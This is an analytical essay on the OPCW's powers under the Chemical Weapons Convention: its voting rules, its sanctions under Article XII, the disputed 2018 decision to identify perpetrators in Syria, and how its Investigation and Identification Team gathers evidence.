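# The OPCW's power to name and penalise users of chemical weapons, and what it suggests for an AI treaty body

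## What the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the OPCW do about a violation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an international body in The Hague with 193 member states. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), a treaty in force since 1997 that bans making, holding and using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. In 2018 the members also gave the OPCW the task of identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The Syrian case is one of the clearest examples of how far an international body can go against one of its own members, so it is worth studying for anyone who wants an enforceable treaty on artificial intelligence.

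The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons. States could still develop and stockpile them, and nobody was responsible for checking on them, as Dorn and Scott (1995) pointed out in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published before the Convention came into force. The Convention also banned development and stockpiling, and it added inspectors and rules for responding to violations. Governments turned to the rules on violations only late in the negotiations. Dorn and Scott thought these rules were far from ideal but better than anything in earlier disarmament treaties, and they expected later treaties to copy them.

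### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers much more than shells and bombs full of nerve gas. The OPCW's text of Article II includes every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the permitted purpose. Munitions designed to release such chemicals also count, as does equipment designed for use with those munitions. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals.

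The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Any other purpose is a weapons purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

For example, whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon depends on its use. Factories use it every day, and a member may hold as much as its industry needs. But the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists it as a choking agent, and a cylinder that is legal in a chemical plant becomes a chemical weapon if it is dropped on a town. Similarly, police may use tear gas on rioters at home, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

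The Convention lists particular chemicals in schedules, but these serve mainly to direct routine inspections. The ban covers any chemical that someone intends as a weapon, including unlisted chemicals and those not yet made. Ralf Trapp, who advised negotiators in the 1980s and then worked on the OPCW's staff for 13 years, wrote in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that this makes the treaty "future proof". But purpose is harder to observe than a substance. A store of chlorine proves very little by itself, and much of the argument over Syria has been about what somebody did with an ordinary chemical.

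### The three organs and their votes

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the OPCW's work among three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties (the Conference), where all members meet, normally once a year. It elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General and approves the budget. One third of the members, currently 65, can force a special session.

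The Executive Council (the Council) has 41 members, who serve for two years and supervise compliance between Conferences. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and the group of Western European and other states ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Within each region, some seats go, as a rule, to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Dorn and Scott called these seats "quasi-permanent", but no state has a formally permanent seat, and none has a veto in any organ.

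The Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) is the OPCW's staff, including its inspectors. They gather facts for the other two organs, which are made up of governments and make the political decisions. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The Director-General heads the Secretariat for a four-year term, renewable once. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, had recently won the post when she visited Damascus in October 2026, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

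The two political organs count votes differently, and the difference matters a good deal when a member stands accused.

Members of the Conference first seek consensus on any matter of substance. If they cannot reach it, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying. After that, the decision can pass with two thirds of the members "present and voting". Under Rule 71 of the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), only valid votes for or against count, and members who abstain "shall be regarded as not voting". If 130 states attend and 30 abstain, the proposal needs two thirds of the remaining 100, which is 67 votes, or just over a third of the membership.

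The Council needs votes in favour from two thirds of all its 41 members, which means 28 votes. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. A proposal with 25 votes in favour, two against and 14 abstentions would fail in the Council but pass easily in the Conference. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021), a Washington think tank that wrote with US interests in mind, studied OPCW voting and classed 38 member states as frequent abstainers. It argued that their abstentions make the Council's threshold harder to reach.

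The Council has no formal duty to seek consensus first. Trapp reports the usual explanation that suspected violations call for quick decisions, which a consensus requirement could easily block. In practice, the Council has still mostly worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

### How a member raises a suspicion

The gentlest procedure is for a member that has a doubt about another to ask it for an explanation. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the member can ask the other state directly, and that state must answer within ten days. It can also ask through the Council, which must forward the question within 24 hours; the other state again has ten days to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the member that asked, it can have the Council demand a further answer, and the Council may have the Director-General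 assemble a group of experts to examine the available information. After that, the member can ask for a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains 60 days after the first request, or is urgent, the member can ask for a special session of the Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members.

States still use this procedure. France joined a request of this kind on 5 March 2026 and followed it with a further note in May, which the Council's chair sent to the members in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). But such a request obliges the other state only to reply, not to give anyone access to a site.

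Under the Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to any place under another member's control to settle a question of possible non-compliance. The inspected state has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border, and it must give access within the site, though it may shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This allowance was a compromise. According to Dorn and Scott, many negotiators in the mid-1980s wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", but several states backed away once they considered having inspectors at their own secret sites. One of them was the United States, which had first proposed the idea.

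The voting rule for challenge inspections is unusual because it favours the accuser. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Council members (31) vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

In July 2025 the Director-General told the Council that no member had requested a challenge inspection, or the related procedure for investigating alleged use, since the Convention came into force in 1997. His note, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), offers one explanation, which is that the drafters had a different security and political environment in mind. States may also be deterred by the risks of making a request. A state that demands an inspection stakes its credibility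 on what the team will find, and if the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it must consider whether to charge that state for some of the cost.

Practical obstacles would also slow an inspection team down. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not named the points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use, although the Convention requires members to provide both.

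The Convention does not empower the OPCW to ask for access to a suspect site on its own initiative, as FDD (2021) stressed in a monograph on international organisations. Its inspectors routinely visit declared facilities, and the Secretariat must tell the Council about any doubt that it cannot clear up with the state concerned. But inspectors can search an undeclared site only if a government is willing to make the accusation.

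When someone may already have used a chemical weapon, two articles apply. Under Article IX, a member can request an inspection, which follows special rules for alleged use. Trapp summarises the inspection team's task as verifying whether chemical weapons were used and, if possible, where they came from. A member that believes it has been attacked, or is under threat of attack, can also ask for help under Article X (*Assistance and Protection Against Chemical Weapons*). The Director-General must then open an investigation within 24 hours and report within 72, with extensions of up to 72 hours at a time. The Council meets within a day of the report and has one more day to decide, this time by simple majority, whether to send further help. This help consists of detectors, protective gear, antidotes, decontamination equipment and advice. The investigation therefore serves to work out what the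 victim needs, and the Council does not decide at that meeting whether to penalise the attacker.

In practice, members have used a more modest tool, the technical assistance visit, in which a member invites a team to take or analyse samples in support of its own investigation. Article VIII lists technical assistance and technical evaluation among the Secretariat's ordinary functions and does not require a Council vote for them. The Director-General's 2025 note lists Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, besides Syria, as places where the Secretariat had carried out non-routine operations of various kinds over the previous decade. An invitation is quick and avoids a fight in the Council, but a state can invite inspectors only onto its own territory. A victim state can have the poison identified this way, but it cannot have inspectors search the laboratory in another country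 where it suspects the poison was made.

### Who decides that a member has broken the treaty

The Convention does not directly say who decides whether a state has violated it. Dorn and Scott noticed the omission in 1995 and concluded that the OPCW's organs had enough latitude to settle the question themselves. Trapp found that the drafters had disagreed during the negotiations. Some insisted that each state would judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide.

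Trapp thinks the text favours the Council, and his case is fairly strong. The Council can take decisions of substance by majority vote, which would make sense for a body meant to rule on contested accusations. The Convention also expressly requires it to address whether any non-compliance has occurred after a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one. In other cases the Council's authority has to be inferred, and an accused state has every reason to dispute that inference.

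The Council's powers are clearer. Under paragraph 36 of Article VIII, it first consults the state concerned and, where appropriate, asks it to put the situation right within a set time. If the Council thinks more is necessary, it can inform all member states, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures to it.

For years the members rarely needed to go so far. Many had simply failed to pass the necessary laws or file their paperwork, and almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. The OPCW treated such cases as deficiencies in implementation and offered help. Trapp writes that it wanted to avoid calling them non-compliance because it feared creating political animosity. He thinks this cooperative approach worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in Syria.

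### The measures in Article XII

The heavier measures are in Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. Its first paragraph makes the Conference responsible for them and requires it to consider whatever the Council has submitted. Each of the other three paragraphs sets out one measure.

| Measure | Who starts it | Who decides | Whom it binds |
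|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction or suspension of rights (paragraph 2) | The Council, after a member misses its deadline | The Conference, by two thirds of votes cast | The OPCW and the member concerned |
| Collective measures (paragraph 3) | Any member or the Council can raise the matter | The Conference, by two thirds of votes cast | Nobody; each state chooses whether to follow |
| Referral to the United Nations (paragraph 4) | Any member or the Council can raise the matter | The Conference, by two thirds of votes cast; in urgent cases the Council, with 28 votes | Nobody; the UN need not act |

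Suspension is possible only after the Council has asked the member to correct a situation that raises problems with its compliance and the member has missed the deadline. The Council then recommends a penalty, which the Conference "may" impose but is free to decline. Both Council steps are matters of substance and need 28 votes, so 14 members can block either one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. An accused state with allies on the Council is safer there than in the full Conference, where abstentions are not counted.

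The penalty has no fixed term. It works as pressure to comply, lasting until the member "undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations". Article XII doesn't list the rights at stake, but obvious candidates from other articles are a vote in the Conference, a seat on the Council and the right to demand a challenge inspection. Paragraph 2 covers only "rights and privileges", so a suspended member must still declare its chemicals, admit inspectors and pay its contributions. The Conference first used the paragraph in April 2021, against Syria. Members had never invoked Article XII in the treaty's first 24 years, according to *Sanctioning Syria*, a blog analysis of that vote on The Trench.

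Under this paragraph, the Conference may "inter alia" (among other things) restrict or suspend a state's rights. A bold majority could read "inter alia" as permission to invent further penalties. The first paragraph supports a narrower reading, because it limits the Conference to the measures set out in the paragraphs that follow, and they include no others. An accused state would certainly argue for the narrower reading.

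Collective measures require a more serious violation than suspension does, but fewer procedural steps. The Conference may recommend them where prohibited activities, especially those banned by the basic prohibitions in Article I, may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the Convention. The treaty paragraph on these measures does not mention a missed deadline or a recommendation from the Council. On the plain text, then, a third of the members could call a special session and two thirds of those voting could recommend collective measures even if the Council were deadlocked.

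But the Conference can only recommend these measures, and each government decides whether to take them. The words "in conformity with international law" suggest that a recommendation does not permit a government to do anything otherwise unlawful. Trapp distinguishes these measures from UN Security Council sanctions and adds that they cannot include force, which remains the Security Council's prerogative. In 2023 the Conference used this paragraph to recommend limits on exports to Syria.

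Referral to the UN is the only measure that the Conference "shall" take, and it applies in cases of particular gravity. The members decide by their usual vote whether a case is grave enough, which weakens the duty. If a case is also urgent, Article VIII requires the Council to go directly to the UN without waiting for the Conference. In both cases, the OPCW sends the UN information and conclusions. The General Assembly can debate them and make recommendations. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Compulsory economic penalties are therefore subject to a veto, even though the drafters kept the veto out of the OPCW.

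Article VIII of the Convention rules out expelling a member, stating that a state party "shall not be deprived of its membership". One practical argument for this rule is that a government outside the OPCW would be free of its inspectors. The Convention also gives the OPCW no power to fine a state or order an embargo. The only automatic penalty is for arrears. A member that owes at least two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Taking away the vote of a member that has used chemical weapons requires the necessary majorities in both the Council and the Conference.

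The International Court of Justice does little to change this. Dorn and Scott explain that the Conference or the Council can ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would carry authority but not be binding. One state can take another to the court for a binding judgment, but only if both accept its jurisdiction. Individuals are more exposed than governments, because every member must make violating the Convention's prohibitions a crime under its own law. Dorn and Scott considered this requirement possibly the most important innovation in the whole system. But prosecutions are left to national courts, and a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to try the people who carried it out.

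## The 2018 decision to identify perpetrators, and how far it reaches

Governments cannot penalise anyone for a chemical attack until somebody establishes who carried it out, and for most of the Syrian civil war the OPCW's staff had no authority to do this. In 2014 the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which looked into reported attacks under an agreement with the Syrian government. Its inspectors could conclude that someone had used a chemical weapon and identify the chemical, but they could not name the user. This was normal. As Meier (2018) pointed out in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, nearly all arms control regimes separate the inspectors who collect information from the governments that judge it.

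### The joint mechanism and the vetoes that ended it

In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with the support of Russia and the United States, created a separate body to name the attackers, the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW. The Council gave it a one-year mandate and renewed it for another year in November 2016.

The JIM blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also found that the Islamic State group (ISIL) had used mustard gas at Marea in 2015 and at Um-Housh in 2016.

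The Joint Investigative Mechanism's second year was due to end on 17 November 2017. The Security Council voted on extending it again on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked to adjourn until 7 November so that members could read the report first, but only four of the 15 members supported him. The extension then won 11 votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Nine are normally enough, but Russia vetoed it.

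The request for a delay was not unreasonable in itself. Ethiopia voted for the extension but said it could not overlook the Russian concerns. Uruguay's ambassador explained that supporters wanted an early vote because the 2016 renewal had come late, and the JIM had been unable to operate for months and had lost many experienced staff.

Nebenzia said that members could vote again once they had discussed the report, which went on to blame Syria. *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reported that Russia rejected the JIM's findings and demanded substantial reforms. On 16 November Russia vetoed a US draft that had 11 votes, while a text that Russia supported won four. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more talks. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it too, its 11th veto on Syria by the count in the Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to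 renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017). The JIM's mandate expired the same day, although Sweden's ambassador had told the Security Council in October that there were still 60 cases of alleged use.

According to Meier, Western governments had also declined to support Russian proposals for an investigative body with a mandate beyond Syria. In January 2018 Russia proposed a new UN body to take over the work of the FFM and the JIM, but the proposal did not win enough support.

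### How the question reached the OPCW

In January 2018, as reports of chemical attacks continued, France brought together a group of states that wanted to identify and punish users of chemical weapons. In March, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Reports of a chemical attack on Douma, near Damascus, emerged on 7 April. A week later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States bombed Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons.

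Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General at the time, openly supported giving the organisation a role in attribution (identifying who used a weapon). *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that he called the lack of attribution a "major gap". On 13 June 2018, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) reported that sarin and chlorine had very likely been used at Ltamenah, in Syria, in March 2017, but no international body then had a mandate to find out who had used them.

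On 29 May, Britain and ten other states had asked for a special session of the Conference. They needed the support of a third of the membership and had it by early June. Some members, including India, thought that waiting for the regular session in November would allow proper consultation. The states behind the request replied that the threat to the Convention was unprecedented, according to *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

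Britain circulated a first draft decision on 13 June and a substantially revised one on 22 June, so members had four days with the final text before the session opened. Malaysia's ambassador later called the result a "rushed job".

### The vote of June 2018

The session opened in The Hague on 26 June with 152 members taking part. Members voted even on the agenda, which they approved by 98 to nine. Thirty states supported the British draft. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. Britain and France spoke against all five, and none passed. The amendments from Belarus and Burundi did best, each with 23 votes for and 78 against, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018).

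Russia and China had submitted a rival draft decision but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi called "Standing up to Protect and Uphold the CWC". Burundi withdrew its draft after the British text passed on 27 June.

The result was 82 in favour and 24 against, with 26 abstentions. The Conference ignores abstentions, so the decision needed 71 of the 106 votes that counted and had 11 to spare. If abstentions had counted, the threshold would have been 88 and the decision would have failed. Russia complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, which is correct but makes no legal difference. Still, only 42% of members voted to give the OPCW its most controversial power, which has made it easier for opponents to question that power's legitimacy.

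The 24 opponents were a mixed group. Some, like Russia and Iran, were defending the Syrian government. But India and South Africa also voted no. India, which had earlier voted against Kazakhstan's amendment, was mainly worried about the procedure and the powers the decision would give the Director-General. Algeria, Azerbaijan and Cuba had supported all five amendments but did not vote against the final text.

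Members had almost always worked by consensus before the 2018 decision, and Meier wrote that they had never changed OPCW procedures so radically by majority vote.

### What the Conference decided

The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), has 25 paragraphs. In it, the Conference condemned the attacks that the JIM had already attributed to Syria and ISIL. It also concluded from the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that Syria could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons, as the Convention required. Three paragraphs deal with identifying perpetrators in other cases, and they differ greatly in force.

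In paragraph 10, the Conference "decides" that the Secretariat "shall put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The Director-General carried out this order by creating the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT).

Besides its geographic limit, the order covers only cases where the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and where the JIM has not issued a report. The IIT therefore can't reopen the Khan Shaykhun case, either to confirm or to overturn the JIM's finding. According to SIPRI, 33 incidents were eligible when the team began work. Its reports go to the Council and to the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration", and the decision attaches no penalty to the reports' findings.

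Paragraph 10 also has no end date. The JIM had to go back to the Security Council every year, where one veto could end it, whereas the IIT continues unless OPCW members vote to stop it or refuse to fund it. Its work has continued since the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, whose government it was set up to investigate. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, from November 2025, said that OPCW staff would continue to attribute attacks in Syria going back to 2013.

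Paragraph 19 applies worldwide, but its wording is weaker, and it gives nobody an instruction, a budget or a deadline. The Conference "affirms" that whenever someone uses a chemical weapon on a member's territory, the people responsible "should be identified". It also "underscores the added value" of an independent investigation by the Secretariat, aimed at "universal attribution".

In paragraph 20 the Conference again used "decides", this time for a smaller task. If a member is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory and asks for help, the Director-General "can provide technical expertise" to identify those responsible, and can bring in outside experts. The member still runs the investigation. This arrangement would have been useless in Syria, where the government was the main suspect and would never have asked for such help. Like a technical assistance visit, it covers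 only the territory of the state that asks for it.

### Whether the power extends beyond Syria

News coverage of the vote would have given many people the impression that the OPCW had gained a general power to identify perpetrators. Euronews' *Chemical weapons watchdog can now name and blame countries for attacks* (2018) opened by reporting that the OPCW had given itself new powers to assign blame, and DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018) opened similarly. On the day of the vote, Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) quoted the first half of paragraph 19 as a key part of the decision.

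The mistake was easy to make because Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, had said before the session that he wanted the OPCW to be able to identify those responsible for future attacks. Human rights groups had also asked for attribution in Syria "and anywhere else", as FIDH (2018), an international human rights federation, put it. Specialists read the text more cautiously. Meier wrote two months later that the OPCW would investigate responsibility first in Syria and "later possibly" elsewhere.

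Fernando Arias, who became Director-General a month after the vote, gave his reading of the decision on 27 November 2025, after several delegations had raised the subject. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), he called the added value of an independent investigation "a principle", but said that paragraph 19, unlike paragraph 10 on Syria, does not task the Secretariat with setting anything up. He added that a power to investigate perpetrators in any member state had been "out of the question" in June 2018. On his reading, if members want a system for another country, the Council or the Conference must create it, case by case.

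The text supports him. The Conference gave a clear order in paragraph 10 but chose softer words in paragraph 19. A standing power under paragraph 19 would make paragraph 20 largely pointless, since the Secretariat would hardly need a state's request for help if it could already investigate on its own initiative. His claim about the politics is harder to check, but the vote makes it plausible. If 12 of the 82 supporters had voted no, the decision would have failed, and a power to investigate any member would have worried many more governments than one confined to Syria.

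Supporters of a wider power could point out that paragraph 19 refers to the Secretariat "conducting" an investigation, which is more than advising a government on its own investigation. Members could fairly use this argument when asking the Conference for a new mandate, but the Conference would still have to grant it.

Even strong advocates of attribution seem to accept that a new decision is needed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the OPCW to name Russia as the user of chemical weapons in Ukraine, and FDD (2025) urged the United States to seek a formal Council decision authorising this, which would take 28 votes. Ukraine called for stronger attribution mechanisms in July 2025, but so far it has obtained something closer to paragraph 20. The Secretariat has committed to providing technical expertise for attribution work led by Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Statement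 to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

Russia agrees with the Director-General that the 2018 decision covers only Syria. But Russia's representative told the Council in October 2025 that the decision was unlawful even there, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

### The legal case against the decision

Russia's objection has two parts. The first is that the Convention does not authorise any organ of the OPCW to assign responsibility, so the members could add that task only by amending the treaty. In practice this would have meant dropping the idea, because under Article XV a single vote against can block an amendment. *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter on the events of 2018, records a similar argument from Iran, that the Convention had not given the Director-General or the Secretariat any right to attribute responsibility.

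Second, Russia argued that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that attribution is one of the most important elements of that power. Two weeks before the vote, Nebenzia had said that the only legitimate way to restore an attribution mechanism was through an agreement in the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

India raised a different objection, that the decision would give the Director-General, as an individual, "unprecedented and unchecked powers". The Convention puts the Secretariat under the supervision of the Council and the Conference.

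Supporters answered that the OPCW already had the authority it needed. Their case rests mainly on two paragraphs of Article VIII, which the Conference cited in the preamble to its decision. Paragraph 19 allows the Conference to take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" that a member raises. Paragraph 20 requires it to oversee the implementation of the Convention, act to promote its object and purpose, and review compliance. Üzümcü had argued in May 2018 that there was "nothing in the Convention that precludes such a role".

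That last argument is not sufficient by itself, because an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, and the treaty's silence does not create one. But lawyers accept a doctrine of implied powers, under which an organisation can do things its founding treaty does not mention if it needs to do them to carry out the tasks the treaty gives it. For example, the International Court of Justice accepted in 1954 that the UN General Assembly could create a tribunal for disputes with UN staff, and in 1962 that the UN could run peacekeeping operations, although the UN Charter mentions neither.

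The argument for the OPCW is similar. The Convention bans the use of chemical weapons and requires the Conference to review compliance with the ban. The Conference can't do that properly if it knows that someone dropped a sarin bomb but isn't allowed to find out who.

### How well the objections hold up

In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the most detailed scholarly attack on the decision. He concludes that the Conference exceeded its authority, that the IIT's costs are not valid OPCW expenses, and that members need not cooperate with the team or accept its findings.

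He is right that the necessary majority does not make a decision lawful, because an organisation can follow its voting rules and still act outside its powers. The International Court of Justice made the same point in 1996, when it refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons because it held that the question fell outside that organisation's work. But the comparison gives his case little support, because nuclear weapons were far from the everyday work of a health agency, whereas the OPCW exists to prevent the use of chemical weapons.

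Orakhelashvili then argues that attribution differs in kind from verification, which in his view concerns the possession of weapons and the truth of a state's declarations. This is the weakest part of his analysis, because the Convention's Verification Annex has a whole part on investigating alleged use. Under its rules, as Meier notes, inspectors could already report information "that might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". The drafters of the 2018 decision deliberately built on this rule by citing it in the preamble and, in paragraph 10, telling the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting on the "origin" of the weapons.

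The annex does not settle everything, because knowing where a weapon came from does not always reveal who used it. A rebel group could fire a shell captured from the army. To name the user, investigators may need satellite images and military analysis that an ordinary inspection would not have included. So the decision extended the Secretariat's work, but it built on a provision already in the treaty.

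Orakhelashvili also says that the OPCW itself had not considered attribution essential over decades of chemical attacks. He gives Iraq in the early 1990s as an example, but the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

His better argument is about which organ identifies the perpetrators. He allows that attribution may not be inherently outside the OPCW's competence, and that the broad wording on overseeing implementation could arguably let the Conference set up its own arrangements. But he disputes the Conference's right to hand the task to the Secretariat, whose role under the Convention is mostly to assist and verify. The Secretariat is supposed to take unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council, and he thinks the Conference reversed this by sending such questions back to the Secretariat.

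A sentence in Article VIII, which he quotes himself, counts against his argument. It requires the Secretariat to carry out "those functions delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". If the Conference may investigate who used a weapon, it is hard to see why it may not delegate the investigation to the Secretariat, the only organ that employs investigators. The Conference did not delegate the final judgment on whether a state had broken the treaty, which would be a different question. The Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020) reports that when Arias presented the IIT's first report in 2020, he said the team had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, and that the Council and the Conference would decide on the next steps.

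This also answers part of India's objection, but the IIT reports directly to the Director-General, and a published finding can do damage before any government has voted on it. Meier expected that OPCW findings might one day help states justify military strikes. India was right that this is a lot of influence for what the Convention set up as a technical office.

The claim that the OPCW encroached on the Security Council's tasks is weaker still. Orakhelashvili, who makes it, concedes that a mechanism to establish responsibility is not in itself an enforcement action and so does not inherently belong to the Security Council alone. The Conference also left alone the cases on which the JIM had reported. As SIPRI puts it, the IIT was working in a space that the Security Council "had abandoned". Supporters certainly meant to get around the Russian veto, and several said openly that they were responding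 to the end of the JIM. But the veto applies to Security Council decisions and does not stop other organisations from using their own powers.

The supporters have the better legal case, but it depends on a generous reading of Article VIII, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably have preferred an explicit amendment. An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice could clarify the matter, but the opponents would struggle to win the two-thirds majority needed for the Conference to request one.

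### The fight over money, and the problem of access

The dispute then moved to the budget. In October 2018 the Council voted on a draft budget for 2019 that included money for attribution. McLeish gives the result as 27 in favour, five against and eight abstentions. The budget failed because it was one vote short of the 28 required. In November the Conference passed it by 99 votes to 27. The Conference also rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a proposal from Russia and China for a working group to review the plans for carrying out the June decision.

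Later that month, the members failed to agree on a final report at their five-yearly review conference. India had warned that voting could undermine consensus, and SIPRI found some support for this warning in the later quarrels over the budget.

Some opponents also doubted that the power's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. An Indian official told SIPRI that the vote was a "pyrrhic victory", because collective enforcement was unlikely to follow. A finding against Syria might end up back in the Security Council, where Russia would veto any action. The FFM needed Syria's agreement to work, and a South African official worried that Syria might withdraw it if the FFM's results led to accusations.

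Orakhelashvili's strongest criticism is also a practical one, that the OPCW's organs could not give the IIT powers comparable to the JIM's. A binding Security Council resolution required Syria to cooperate fully with the JIM and give it access to relevant places, people and materials. He doubted that investigators without such powers could achieve what the JIM was meant to achieve. The Syrian government under Assad did refuse to help the IIT, which had to build its first cases without it.

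## How investigators establish who carried out an attack

When the IIT started work in June 2019, it lacked the resources to investigate all 33 incidents open to it, so it chose among them using criteria set out in its first report (OPCW, 2020). It considered how many people each attack had killed or injured, how much reliable evidence the FFM seemed to have, and which chemical was involved. It also looked for clusters of similar attacks. The team shortlisted nine incidents and began with three that had happened within a week of one another in March 2017 at Ltamenah, a rebel-held village near the city of Hama.

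These criteria are sensible, but they favour attacks that left good evidence, so the results are not a representative survey of chemical warfare in Syria. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports covering seven attacks.

| Report | Place and date of attack | Agent | Party named | Years from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin (24 and 30 March); chlorine (25 March) | Syrian air force | 3.0 |
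| Second, April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 3.2 |
| Third, January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 4.8 |
| Fourth, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | ISIL | 8.5 |
| Fifth, January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 9.3 |

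The Tiger Forces were an elite unit that fought for the Assad government on several fronts. The Marea attack in the table came 11 days after the one that the JIM had attributed to ISIL in the same town.

The gap between attack and report has grown from three years to more than nine, partly because the IIT took up some of the older attacks last. The IIT also has to wait for the FFM to confirm each attack, and the FFM did not report on Kafr Zeita until January 2022, more than five years after the attack. The IIT began investigating who was responsible in March 2024, nearly seven and a half years after the attack, and finished in December 2025. The Douma case moved faster, but according to Bassam Alahmed's *The 3rd Report of the OPCW Confirms the Government’s Use of Chlorine*, the IIT did not begin until January 2021, almost two years after the FFM had finished.

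Opponents have argued that the team's conclusions were never in doubt. A statement that the United Nations (2020) circulated called the findings of the first report "entirely predictable", on the grounds that Western countries had imposed the team on the OPCW. The report that blamed ISIL is only weak evidence against this charge, because no government was defending ISIL. Checking the strength of the evidence in each case is a better test.

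### Gathering evidence without the power to demand it

The IIT cannot summon witnesses or order a government to hand over documents, so it has to ask for cooperation. For the Ltamenah report, it received help from 16 member states, interviewed 20 people and used the files of the FFM and the JIM. It also commissioned satellite imagery and laboratory work. The Syrian government refused to let the team in, although a 2013 Security Council resolution required Syria to give the OPCW "immediate and unfettered access" to sites and people. The team chose not to hold this refusal against Syria in drawing its conclusions.

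Because the team relies on volunteers, outsiders cannot check everything. In its public reports, the OPCW often attributes a fact to "multiple sources" or to unnamed member states. For example, unnamed states told the team that former members of Branch 450, a Syrian unit that used to store, mix and load chemical agents, were at the Shayrat airbase in late March 2017. A reader can't tell which states these were, or whether they had a stake in the outcome. The team's main safeguard is to compare separate sources and rely on how the evidence fits together rather than on any single item. The team has good reasons for secrecy. Several sources told it that people who knew about chemical attacks faced threats, and it does not approach a possible witness if it believes that contact would endanger that person.

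Investigators also have to show that the physical evidence in the laboratory is what was collected at the scene, and that nobody tampered with it on the way. They do this with a record called the chain of custody. The IIT never reached Ltamenah, and the FFM received one important bomb fragment on 19 February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. To account for those months, the IIT interviewed people about how they had collected the fragment and what had happened to it afterwards. It checked their accounts against videos from the time, after a specialist institute had confirmed where the videos were filmed. The IIT set aside a second fragment from the same crater because it could not fully confirm the fragment's history or what it had come from.

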